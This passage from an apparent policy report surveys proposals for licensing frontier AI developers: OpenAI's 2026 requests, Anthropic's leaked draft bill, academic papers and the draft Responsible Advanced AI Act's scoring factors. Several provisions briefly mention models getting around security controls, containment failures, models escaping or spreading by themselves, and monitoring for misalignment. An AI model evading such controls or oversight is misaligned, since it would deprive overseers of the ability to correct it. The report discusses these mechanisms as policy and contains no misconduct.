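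OpenAI pressed its case again on 9 September 2026, asking Congress to act before the end of its session (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Among other things, it asked for common protocols for independent assessment, clear rules on reporting incidents, and compulsory monitoring for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that its developers did not intend. Developers would also have to give prompt written notice when a model got around security controls. Complying with that last duty would depend on reporting lines as well as software, because staff would have to notice the breach and have a way to report it outside the company.

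The company also asked for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. This would be a stronger demand than the June blueprint's if a model had to pass the evaluation and someone had the authority to block its deployment. OpenAI supported four state bills, including a California bill setting standards for auditors.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, but also described its provisions in some detail.

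The draft would require outside evaluators to assess a developer's practices as well as its models for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A developer that wanted a serious audit could still pay for one, but the rule would fail with developers that didn't, where it matters most. OpenAI's blueprint would at least have CAISI certify the organisations that do technical assessments.

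Blocking a dangerous model would also be hard. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. So even if evaluators found that a company's safety practices had collapsed, the government would still have to convince the court that a particular model was dangerous.

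Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on companies' security protocols, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

### The charge that licences protect large companies

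People suspected the companies' motives from the start. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May 2023 hearing, Marcus warned that an agency might appear to act while changing little, and that its rules might be so burdensome that only big companies could follow them. Blumenthal also cautioned that rules can help "the big guys get bigger". Hawley said agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead.

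Altman had raised the danger to small companies just before Marcus spoke. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that Congress should not slow down startups or open-source projects. Smaller developers would still have to follow some rules, since a small model can also do great harm. OpenAI has kept to this position in writing. In its 2023 comment it asked for rules that let all companies compete fairly, and in its 2026 blueprint it warned against "locking today's industry structure into law". But Altman also told Booker that one benefit of having few companies at the leading edge was that there were fewer to watch, although he wanted enough to give consumers a choice.

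The organisational conditions the companies proposed only weakly support the charge. Altman said that few companies would be able to train frontier models because of the resources required. An ethics official, a risk assessment and a yearly audit probably cost very little by comparison, so a newcomer that can afford the computing power can also afford a compliance team. OpenAI's blueprint also limits the yearly audit to large frontier developers.

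The licensing threshold in OpenAI's 2023 comment might have favoured challengers. Read literally, it covers only models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. A rival would not have needed a licence to match those models, but OpenAI would have needed one to surpass them.

The wording of the safeguards is more favourable to the leading companies. "State-of-the-art" safeguards are the best available, and the companies with the most money and staff are likely to set that level. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for releasing GPT-4. If a regulator adopted those standards, OpenAI would already comply, while a competitor with a different but equally safe method would have to prove that the method was good enough.

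The companies already did much of what they proposed. OpenAI tested its models before release and IBM had an ethics board, so neither would have had to change much. In 1991, nuclear advisers similarly expected managers who read about safety culture to reply that they already did these things. The conditions would still be useful, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice when money runs short or a competitor gets ahead, and a legal duty would make that harder.

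OpenAI's two papers would not require a developer to prove that its managers are fit or that its past record is good. A regulator could use those tests to exclude new companies, which have no record to show, so the omission counts against the charge that licensing is meant to keep newcomers out. The omission also suits an established company, because a regulator could examine its record in detail.

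The companies less keen on licensing also had commercial interests at stake. IBM wanted rules aimed at whoever deploys AI to the public, and Montgomery told Durbin that IBM sold few products directly to consumers. Nvidia's Dally said AI tools should be widely available and not "concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". Nvidia had 40,000 companies using its platforms, and it might have lost customers if licensing had reduced the number of AI developers.

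By 2026 the complaint had changed, and critics accused Anthropic of protecting itself from the government. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, thought the company worried more about officials enforcing rules against it than about whether they could enforce rules against everyone. Stanciuc observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and related OpenAI's list to the abilities of well-resourced firms. But neither OpenAI's June blueprint nor Anthropic's draft would make a newcomer get a licence, so they could not keep rivals out in the way Marcus had feared.

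## What did the academic papers on frontier regulation say about the developer?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the most detailed early account of a frontier AI licence, two months before Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. Its 24 listed authors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They noted that being listed did not necessarily mean endorsing every claim. They wrote far more about testing models than about running a company, but they did name some organisational conditions for a licence.

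### Three problems and three building blocks

Anderljung and colleagues started from three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt or adapt a model. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep looking for ways around them. Models also spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

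A model can be stolen before its release, so a regulator that looked only at finished models would check the developer's security too late. The group therefore wanted regulation to begin during development.

The proposed regime had three building blocks. The first was a process for writing safety standards, which would involve AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, other academics and consumer representatives. The second was giving the regulator information through registration and reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers, and audits of companies "against established safety and risk-management frameworks". The third was enforcement, which could range from voluntary certification to fines by a supervisory authority to licensing.

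The group would require licences only for the riskiest AI activities, and only if other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified.

A supervisory authority could also inspect sites, publish the names of companies that broke the rules and, in extreme cases, shut a company out of the market. The example given was a developer that repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals, caused billions of dollars of damage and ignored the regulator's explicit instructions. A company's past conduct would therefore eventually count against it, but only after a great deal of harm.

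In the same passage, the group cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as an example from finance. This American law lets the securities regulator bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies. The group did not propose an equivalent for AI, but the example is the closest the paper comes to judging a developer's leaders.

### What a licensee would have to show

Anderljung and colleagues described a deployment licence, which a developer would need to release a new frontier model widely, and a development licence, which it might also need to train one. They added in a footnote that either licence could cover "the activity or the entity", but did not explore the choice. Licensing the entity would have raised the question of who runs it.

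For the development licence they gave three examples of conditions:

- security good enough to protect models from theft
- registers of risks and safety incidents
- a risk assessment before each new training run

All three are organisational criteria, and an inspector could check them without testing a model. The inspector could pick an entry from the incident register and ask what happened next. But the wording requires only that the register exist, so a developer that recorded near misses and changed nothing would still comply.

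To get and keep a deployment licence, a developer would have to meet safety standards. It would test the model for dangerous capabilities and check whether the model reliably does what the developer intends. Outside experts would also examine the model. The developer would then follow a fixed protocol for making a release decision based on the assessed risk, and would keep watching for new risks afterwards.

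The suggested protocol had four levels. A model with no severe risk would need no extra restrictions. If the assessment left notable uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period, perhaps a year. If some uses were dangerous, the developer would add safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If the model had severe risks that the developer could not reduce with enough confidence, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework lacks this kind of criterion for the model itself, under which a bad result would block the release.

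The duties after release depend more on the organisation. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers regularly repeat a lighter risk assessment, for example every three months, and keep the technical and legal ability to withdraw a model at short notice. Somebody at the company must have the authority to order a withdrawal, which will cost money and annoy customers, but Anderljung and colleagues did not specify who.

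Its advice on outside scrutiny is more specific. Auditors would look at the procedures for assessing risk as well as the results. They would need experience with the latest models and enough access, money and time, because a shallow audit can give false assurance. The results should be published or go to a regulator.

Internal governance appears near the end, in a list of additional practices that the group thought might suit frontier models but needed more work. The group suggested that developers adopt governance practices suited to the risks of frontier AI, perhaps borrowing from enterprise risk management, a system for tracking all of a company's major risks together. Its one example was an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's own controls and is independent of the people who run them. A regulator could make this a condition of the deployment licence by including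 it in the safety standards, but the group did not list it among the conditions for the development licence.

The paper proposes no conditions on a developer's board of directors or culture, and it would not require applicants to show that their executives are competent or honest. The group cited the same licensed industries that OpenAI had cited a month earlier and, like OpenAI, did not propose adopting those industries' scrutiny of managers.

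One reason for restraint was the burden on smaller companies. The group suggested that governments could subsidise compliance for small organisations. They also acknowledged that licensing might concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that a regulator short of expertise could come to depend on the industry.

### What experts had already endorsed

More demanding organisational criteria were available at the time. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, May 2023) surveyed experts on what leading AI developers should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung worked on both the survey and the licensing paper, which cites the survey several times.

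The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May and asked respondents to rate 50 statements about what developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every statement had a positive average rating, and the average across all 50 was 1.39.

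The table compares the licensing paper with some of the survey's statements. The figures in brackets are average agreement.

| Point | Examples of development licence conditions | Elsewhere in the licensing paper | Available in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Nothing | Nothing, apart from the Sarbanes-Oxley example | A chief risk officer (1.4), and background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees (1.3) |
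| Board and reporting lines | Nothing | Nothing | A risk committee of the board (1.4) |
| Risk programme and resources | Security against theft, and a risk assessment before training | Repeated assessments after release, and ideas from enterprise risk management | A significant share of staff working on safety (1.7), risk assessment before training (1.6) and enterprise risk management (1.0) |
| Internal checks | Nothing | Internal audit, as an additional practice | An internal audit team (1.3) |
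| Speaking up and incident learning | Registers of risks and incidents | Whistleblower protection and incident reporting | Reporting of safety incidents (1.7) and an emergency response plan (1.6) |
| Record and culture | Nothing | Loss of market access after very serious violations | Avoiding hype when releasing models (1.2) |

The experts supported a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team, but less strongly than they supported testing. Risk assessment before deployment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities both averaged 1.9. Outside audits of models averaged 1.8, compared with 1.3 for outside audits of a company's governance. The licensing paper reports that 87 per cent of respondents supported governance audits.

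Schuett and colleagues suggested that the difference may have arisen because governance audits were less familiar. Respondents seemed least familiar with enterprise risk management, where a quarter answered "I don't know", and the researchers admitted they should have explained it better. From public information, no leading AI developer seemed to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team in the spring of 2023. The researchers expected good practice to develop inside companies first, then pass into industry standards and finally into law. On that view, the licensing paper appeared before there was any practice to write down. But banks already had all three structures, and a legislature could have copied them without waiting for AI companies to try them.

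The survey questions were about what developers should do, not what the law should require, so the results do not show that experts wanted these structures as conditions of a licence. A respondent might favour a chief risk officer but object to a regulator choosing between candidates. The researchers also suspected that the abstract wording made agreement easier. The sample was small, and they had picked people largely from the field of AI safety and governance.

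Staff at AI companies agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16. They also showed more support than everyone else for background checks on leaders (1.6 against 1.2), but less support than academics for telling the government before deploying a powerful system (0.5 against 1.5). There were so few respondents that neither of these last two differences was statistically significant. Both would fit a preference among company staff for good governance that the company controls itself.

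### What academics told the Senate in 2023

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was one of the academics who testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee that year. Appearing beside Altman in May, he asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, and an agency that could recall a product later. Both proposals concern the product rather than the developer's conduct, but he also warned about the company itself, saying that somebody could buy OpenAI and change its direction.

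Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified in July that regulators should take systems off the market if the systems crossed certain lines, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. He would not accept it as an excuse if developers said their models were too unpredictable to guarantee that this wouldn't happen. Regulators would judge the model's behaviour, but the developer would have to prove that it understood its own system.

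Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who spoke at the same hearing, came closer to proposing that the organisation itself be licensed. He wanted governments to limit who has access to powerful AI systems, and to impose protocols, duties and oversight on those who do. To decide who may have access, a regulator needs some view of which people and companies are trustworthy.

In September Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor who warned about box-checking, argued that companies' ethical principles were no substitute for law because companies have little reason to give up profit voluntarily. He called for duties of loyalty and care towards the people affected by AI. A duty of loyalty would cover conduct that an audit might miss, such as keeping a profitable feature after staff had found that it harmed users. But courts usually enforce such duties after a breach, so the duties are harder to use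 as a test for licence applicants, who may not have done anything yet.

### Approval on the FDA's model

Marcus was one of many people who suggested the FDA as a model. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the agency, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product only if its maker has run experiments of a required standard. They doubted that it would transfer easily to frontier AI, because it is hard to say what the "product" is, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies may take part in building and using one system. Under their definition, the licence depends on evidence about the product, so the maker's competence matters mainly because a careless company will run poor experiments.

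*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable, calling for serious consideration of an approval regime for frontier AI, but only after preparatory work by government. The case for approval rests partly on incentives. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak argued that rich technology companies treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA can't sell its drug. They also cited the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Licensing could similarly reveal more about how AI developers are managed. If a licence depended on evidence that safety warnings reached the board, developers would start to collect that evidence.

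The FDA also looks at the company more than the comparison usually suggests. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that an application to sell a vaccine includes information about the manufacturer, and the agency sometimes inspects the manufacturer before it decides. For drugs, inspectors may check whether a factory is ready for commercial production, whether its methods match those in the application, and whether the submitted data are sound. An AI regulator could similarly visit a developer's testing team and trace a reported result back to the original logs. The inspection would assess how the company works, but not whether its directors are fit for their posts.

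Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, compared four ways of regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They distinguished proposals that license companies or practitioners from those that approve systems. They put the Graham–Warren bill in the first group and likened it to occupational licensing, which requires doctors and lawyers to show a certain level of skill. The comparison is loose because the bill includes no test of competence.

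The group had strong doubts about licensing. A crash test works because engineers know how people use cars, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so it is hard to set a standard for it in advance. Developers also update their models often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA has been experimenting with plans that let medical device manufacturers make certain updates under the original approval. Its median review time for standard drug applications was about ten months in 2018, which would be slow for AI.

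Organisational criteria would avoid part of this problem. If a regulator has checked that a company tests every update and that the testers can stop a release, it has less need to approve each update itself. The regulator would still have to repeat the check, which would cost money. Guha and colleagues doubted that the government could hire enough technical experts, and judging how well a safety team works takes at least as much skill as reading a test score.

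The academic papers also raised objections that apply especially to judging people. Some studies of occupational licensing found that it improved the quality of service, while others found that ever stricter requirements brought smaller gains. Licensing rules for medicine and plumbing, combined with racist admissions by unions and professional schools, also sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in those trades. A vague test of character for AI executives could likewise favour people who resemble those already in charge.

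In the end the group did not recommend a licence. They wanted companies to report harmful incidents and saw promise in independent audits under a supervisory body like the one that oversees American accounting firms. They advised against a single new AI regulator because at least eight federal agencies already had relevant powers. These audits could examine a developer's conduct, but a bad finding would not by itself take away the developer's right to operate.

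### Principles or detailed rules

Whichever tool a legislature picks, it must decide how precisely to describe what it wants. It can set a principle, which states the result and leaves the developer to choose the method, or a rule, which states the method. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) compares the two for nine safety practices and considers who should fill in the detail, for example the legislature, a regulator or the developers.

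An internal check on safety decisions could take either form. The wording here is invented for illustration:

- **As a principle:** "A developer must ensure that people independent of the development team check its safety decisions effectively."
- **As a rule:** "A developer must have an internal audit team that reports to the board, examines the risk assessment for every release, and delivers its findings at least ten working days beforehand."

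An inspector could enforce the rule by comparing two dates and reading an organisation chart, but a timid team that found nothing wrong would pass as long as it reported on time. The ten-day wait could also do harm by delaying an urgent repair for a dangerous flaw. The principle would allow the repair and let the inspector object to the timid team. But a developer could ask two researchers from another project to look over the assessment and call that an effective check. The regulator would then have to explain why it was not, perhaps to a court.

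Schuett and his co-authors recommended starting mainly with principles, because nobody yet knew which detailed practices worked best and rules written too early could lock in poor ones. Regulators would closely watch how developers met the principles and quickly build their own expertise. As good practices became clear, they could turn more of the requirements into rules.

This plan depends on expertise that Guha and colleagues expected the government to lack. If the regulator can't challenge a developer's reading of a principle, the developer effectively writes its own rule. Guha and colleagues warned that if Congress passed only general principles, it would leave the hard decisions to companies and officials. But they also warned that disagreement over the details could lead Congress to pass nothing, as had happened with privacy law.

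Evidence from auditing gives some support to rules. New York City required bias audits of AI hiring tools, then twice delayed enforcement after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. One study found that detailed rules for financial audits in Belgium reduced errors and made auditors more independent. Neither case involved frontier AI, and the auditing of company accounts is well over a century older than the auditing of AI developers.

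Vague requirements are a bigger problem under licensing, because an applicant must satisfy the regulator before it can start work. A new company can't tell from the word "effective" how many auditors to hire. British financial regulators apply a broad "fit and proper" test, but applicants can learn from years of earlier decisions. A new AI regulator would have no earlier decisions to point to, so it would probably need to publish examples of acceptable arrangements along with its first principles.

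### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have mostly developed the idea of examining a developer before it trains a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out requirements that would tighten gradually. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As the risks grew, they might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually a run might need the regulator's approval in advance, as some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches do.

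The safety case would probably include evidence about the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of the company's information security, and plans for testing. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested security and a risk assessment before training, but under the 2023 conditions a company could complete the assessment without anyone having to approve it. With advance approval, the regulator would have to be satisfied that the assessment was thorough, and could send back a weak one before the company had used its computing budget. The proposal also builds on existing practice, since an expensive training run already involves a lot of planning and internal checks.

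*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would place the safety case at a similar point. Before starting to develop a model, a developer would have to argue that it will be safe to release, and would then deal with the regulator at each later stage. The paper compares this to nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. For AI, the equivalent of a reactor's accident prevention would include keeping systems off outside networks and stopping anyone from copying the weights out. These physical and technical protections work only if staff respect them, since an engineer can defeat them by connecting a forbidden laptop to save an hour.

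The same paper defends approval regulation against a developer who might argue that its model's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. It says approval regulation has enough procedural safeguards to protect a company with a grievance. Those safeguards would matter even more if a regulator could refuse a licence because it distrusted the management, since that judgement is harder to check than a test result.

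*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers that meet their technical standards for safety and security. Certification would be voluntary, unlike a licence, but a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The private body could withdraw that protection if the developer stopped complying, for example because its security had deteriorated, even if it had released nothing new. Because the certificate would cover the developer and depend on continuing compliance, the scheme is more like a company licence than the approval of a single model.

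The proposal relies on competition between private certifiers to produce better methods of oversight. Competition could also lower standards, as Charlie Bullock predicted for the auditors in Anthropic's draft bill, and the legal protection would give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Much would depend on whether the government supervised the certifiers and could remove the lax ones.

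In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, one of the 2023 licensing paper's 24 authors, argues that AI governance has concentrated on the content of rules and needs more attention to the legal systems that make and enforce them. Her examples include registering frontier models and creating regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete for business under government supervision. The government would license these regulators, so it would have to judge whether the people in charge of them are competent and independent enough to do the job, a test the earlier papers seldom applied to AI developers.

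## What would the draft Responsible Advanced AI Act have judged applicants on?

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had urged Congress to pass the senators' framework, drafted the Responsible Advanced AI Act, which would have had officials judge AI developers as well as their models. A panel would have scored each applicant's plans, resources, reputation and willingness to keep its promises. Neither the senators' framework nor OpenAI's 2023 comment includes such a test.

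The Center announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Act was model legislation, a complete draft for members of Congress to adopt in whole or in part. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it clause by clause in his essay *RTFB* (2024), supporting most of its aims but objecting to several of its methods.

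### Four tiers of concern

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head with the Senate's consent. A developer's duties would depend on its system's tier.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Systems unlikely to pose major security risks, which at first means less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
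| Medium concern | Systems with a small chance of gaining a dangerous capability, which at first means 10^24 operations or more | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80 per cent on any of certain benchmarks |
| High concern | Systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Get permits and take precautions |
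| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months of the bill's passage | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

Developers of medium-concern systems would only have to register and report. Licensing would start at the high-concern tier. Because the tiers depend on the system, a small company with a dangerous model would need the same permits as Google, unlike under the Graham–Warren platform licence.

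For the top tier, the agency would consider whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned with the developer's intentions, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected systems in this tier to fail such tests, so he read the provision as a ban until better techniques exist, and a good record would not exempt a developer from it.

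### The four permits

Senator Ossoff had asked in 2023 which activity would need a licence. The Center's bill would require a separate permit at each of four stages:

- **Hardware:** The permit would cover one particular collection of equipment.
- **Training:** It would cover one system, with features that the developer had declared in advance.
- **Model weights:** It would let the holder possess one particular set of weights.
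- **Deployment:** It would cover the final version of the model and a specific set of users.

A company would have to apply again if its equipment, model or users changed substantially. Mowshowitz understood the reasoning but worried that companies would constantly need permits during ordinary business. He also could not tell what would count as a new feature.

Some applicants could use a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples of eligible systems include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generators. The fast track is much like the exemption the Center had wanted in the senators' framework. Mowshowitz thought eligibility should depend mostly on what a system can do, because a developer might not keep to the use it declares.

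### From application to decision

An ordinary application would go through these steps:

1. The agency issues rules on how to score applications and what an applicant needs for approval. It updates the criteria at least once a year. The rules can require precautions such as outside audits, attempts to break into the developer's systems, limits on computing power, and insurance.
2. The developer applies and pays a fee. The bill does not set the amount, but it provides exemptions for research, fast-track and open-source applications, and support for small businesses.
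3. Three judges, picked at random from people the administrator has appointed, review the application with help from private technical evaluators.
4. The panel has 60 days to decide, though the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to keep to this.
5. The panel approves or rejects the application, asks for revisions, or attaches conditions.
6. A developer that loses can go to an appeal board with fixed membership, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

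Random selection makes it harder for a company or an official to arrange a friendly panel. It also means two panels might score the same application differently, and a developer that had already bought its equipment could lose money if it drew the stricter one.

Mowshowitz thought the appeals protected the wrong side, because they give the company several chances to win approval. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake a court can make. For frontier AI, he argued, the worst mistake is to approve a dangerous model. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's invitation, pointed out that, as a counterweight, a second official in the agency would have legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough.

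A company could contest its own score more easily than it could contest the scoring rules. If the agency made a scoring criterion stricter, a court could weaken the new rule only on clear and convincing evidence either that weakening it posed no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

### What section 8(f) would measure

Section 8(f) lists scoring factors that concern the applicant itself. Mowshowitz reports that they include:

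- its plan for getting liability insurance or otherwise reducing risks
- its plan for detecting and reporting incidents
- its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities"
- its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to successfully execute the plans" it submits for the permit

Any competent company could write the two plans, but the other factors depend on what the applicant has done before and what it can do now. Suppose a developer predicted that its last model could not find serious software flaws, and the model then found dozens. The developer would have a poor forecasting record, even if nobody had misused the model.

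Sections 8(g) to 8(j) contain the factors for each type of permit:

- **Hardware (8(g)):** The panel would look at how the applicant checks its customers, its cybersecurity, and its protection against physical theft.
- **Weights (8(h)):** It would look at whether the applicant knows who its customers really are, how it prevents theft, whether it limits access to people with permits, and how dangerous the weights are.
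- **Training (8(i)):** It would look at the most capable system the developer intends to build, why that is safe, and whether the developer has a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop. The developer would need a plan for surprises, including a possible halt to training, and protection against the model escaping. It would also have to set out who in the company and the government gets what information, and when.
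- **Deployment (8(j)):** It would look at evidence that the system is aligned, and at plans to trace its use, monitor it and shut it down. It would also consider whether the system could help build weapons, speed up AI research, or survive and spread by itself.

Some of these criteria, such as the danger of the weights and the evidence of alignment, concern the model, while protection against theft concerns what the company does. Unlike the others, 8(f) would let the panel consider whether the applicant was likely to carry out its plans. The panel would read the developer's forecast for its next model under 8(i), and would use 8(f) to check whether its earlier forecasts had come true. A plan to halt training if the model becomes too capable would count in the applicant's favor under 8(i), but the panel could discount it under 8(f) if the company had kept training despite a similar warning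 the year before.

An applicant's willingness is close to safety culture, which the NRC has avoided making a condition of a licence. The Center's bill would also make it a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, for an applicant to fraudulently claim that it intended to take safety precautions.

A good reputation would not be enough for every application. Mowshowitz concluded that a model with openly published weights would fail five of the eight deployment considerations. A developer can't trace, monitor or shut down copies that other people run on their own machines, and users can train the alignment out of them. The bill would still require the agency to weigh the benefits of open development and forbid it from refusing applications automatically.

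The table sets the bill's provisions against the six-point checklist, along with a question that each would leave to the agency.

| Point | Closest provision in the 2024 draft | What the agency would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | The applicant's abilities | Whether to examine named executives or only the company as a whole |
| Board and reporting lines | A plan for who gets what information during training | Whether directors have to be among them |
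| Risk programme and resources | The applicant's resources, and its plan for insurance or other ways to reduce risk | How much money and how many staff are enough |
| Internal checks | A plan for responding when capabilities differ from the forecast | Who in the company can order a halt |
| Speaking up and incident learning | An incident plan, and legal protection for whistleblowers | Whether an incident has to lead to changes |
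| Record and culture | Forecasting record, reputation and willingness | Whose opinion counts as reputation, and what shows willingness |

### How the weights could reverse a decision

The bill lists the factors but lets the agency set their weights and the pass mark. Those choices could matter as much as the factors themselves. In an invented example, a new company with a careful plan and an established company with a thin one both apply for training permits, and the pass mark is 70 out of 100.

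| Factor (invented figures) | New company's score | Established company's score | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | 90 | 60 | 60% | 30% |
| Insurance and incident plans | 80 | 70 | 20% | 20% |
| Forecasting record | 40 | 80 | 10% | 20% |
| Resources, abilities, reputation and willingness | 40 | 90 | 10% | 30% |

Under the first set of weights, the new company scores 78 and gets its permit, while the established company scores 67 and does not. Under the second set, the new company scores 63 and the established company scores 75, which reverses both decisions even though neither company has changed anything.

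The second set also lets a good reputation make up for a weak training plan, which the agency could prevent by setting a minimum score for the plan. With a minimum of 65, the established company would fail under either set. The new company would still fail under the second set, because a minimum on one factor does not help an applicant with no record.

Mowshowitz called the factors a great start but disliked turning them into points. He did not want an official to grant a permit because a company had ticked seven boxes out of ten. He would have made more of the factors firm requirements, so that a developer could know, before spending its money, what it had to do. Under the bill, the weight given to each factor could change between the year a company built a data centre and the year it applied for a training permit.

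Congress might also struggle to overrule the agency's choice. Federal law stops an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule after Congress has disapproved it. The bill would treat a rule as different if the agency changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. If that applied to pass marks, the agency could replace a rejected mark of 70 with one of 56 or 84. Mowshowitz wanted the provision removed.

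### Favouritism and bad faith

Mowshowitz took the reputation factor to mean that following the rules would not entitle a company to a permit, and that officials could turn down a company that made them uncomfortable or had annoyed them. He suggested that this could be a prelude to refusing Elon Musk a permit, or to locking out newcomers in general.

The bill has some protection against favouritism besides the random panels. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. These rules address officials' financial ties to the industry, but they would do less about a president with a grudge, because the president would nominate the administrator, who would appoint the judges.

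But Mowshowitz conceded that ignoring reputation has a drawback too. If a regulator may not consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, its rules have to ensure safety even when the company is, which makes them stricter for everyone. He thought some gaps would remain whatever the rules were. For example, a regulator that could not take honesty into account would have to demand full test logs from every developer, or send someone to watch the tests, even where it might otherwise have accepted a summary from a developer with a clean record. Mowshowitz did not resolve this dilemma, and concluded that the draft called for too much trust in officials.

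Another federal licence shows how an agency can make reputation less vague. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) licenses investment funds, and its *Evaluation of license applicants* lists "business reputation" among the factors considered, along with adherence to legal and ethical standards and a history of working successfully as a team. The agency interviews the managers, searches public records and uses background investigations. An AI agency could similarly limit reputation to matters it can document, such as broken safety commitments, and let the applicant answer them. Refusal would affect an AI developer more, though, because it could not train its model without a permit, whereas a fund can invest without an SBA licence.

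Critics of the bill objected to much more than the reputation factor. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning that people would need the government's permission before publishing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said it was the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. Robins was enthusiastic about the bill but thought it relied heavily on senior officials embracing its purpose.

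The government can single out a developer without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Cato Institute noted that Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get the controls lifted, and argued that even a prescriptive vetting law from Congress would bring published reasons and a chance to appeal. By that standard, the draft Act's scoring system would have given Anthropic more protection than it had, even though the system counted reputation as a factor.

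### The 2025 version

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a second version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, in April. The bill would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Before a frontier system could get a deployment permit, independent auditors would have to certify that it had enough safeguards against a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing the permit.

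Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, described the new scheme as more "Republican-friendly", with more private auditing and less bureaucracy and administrative law. He also argued for making audits compulsory because developers that volunteer for outside evaluation can restrict what the evaluators see, and most evaluations cover a preview of the model instead of the version the company will sell. If the law required an audit, and the office could block deployment when it was not satisfied, developers would have a reason to give auditors the access and time they asked for.

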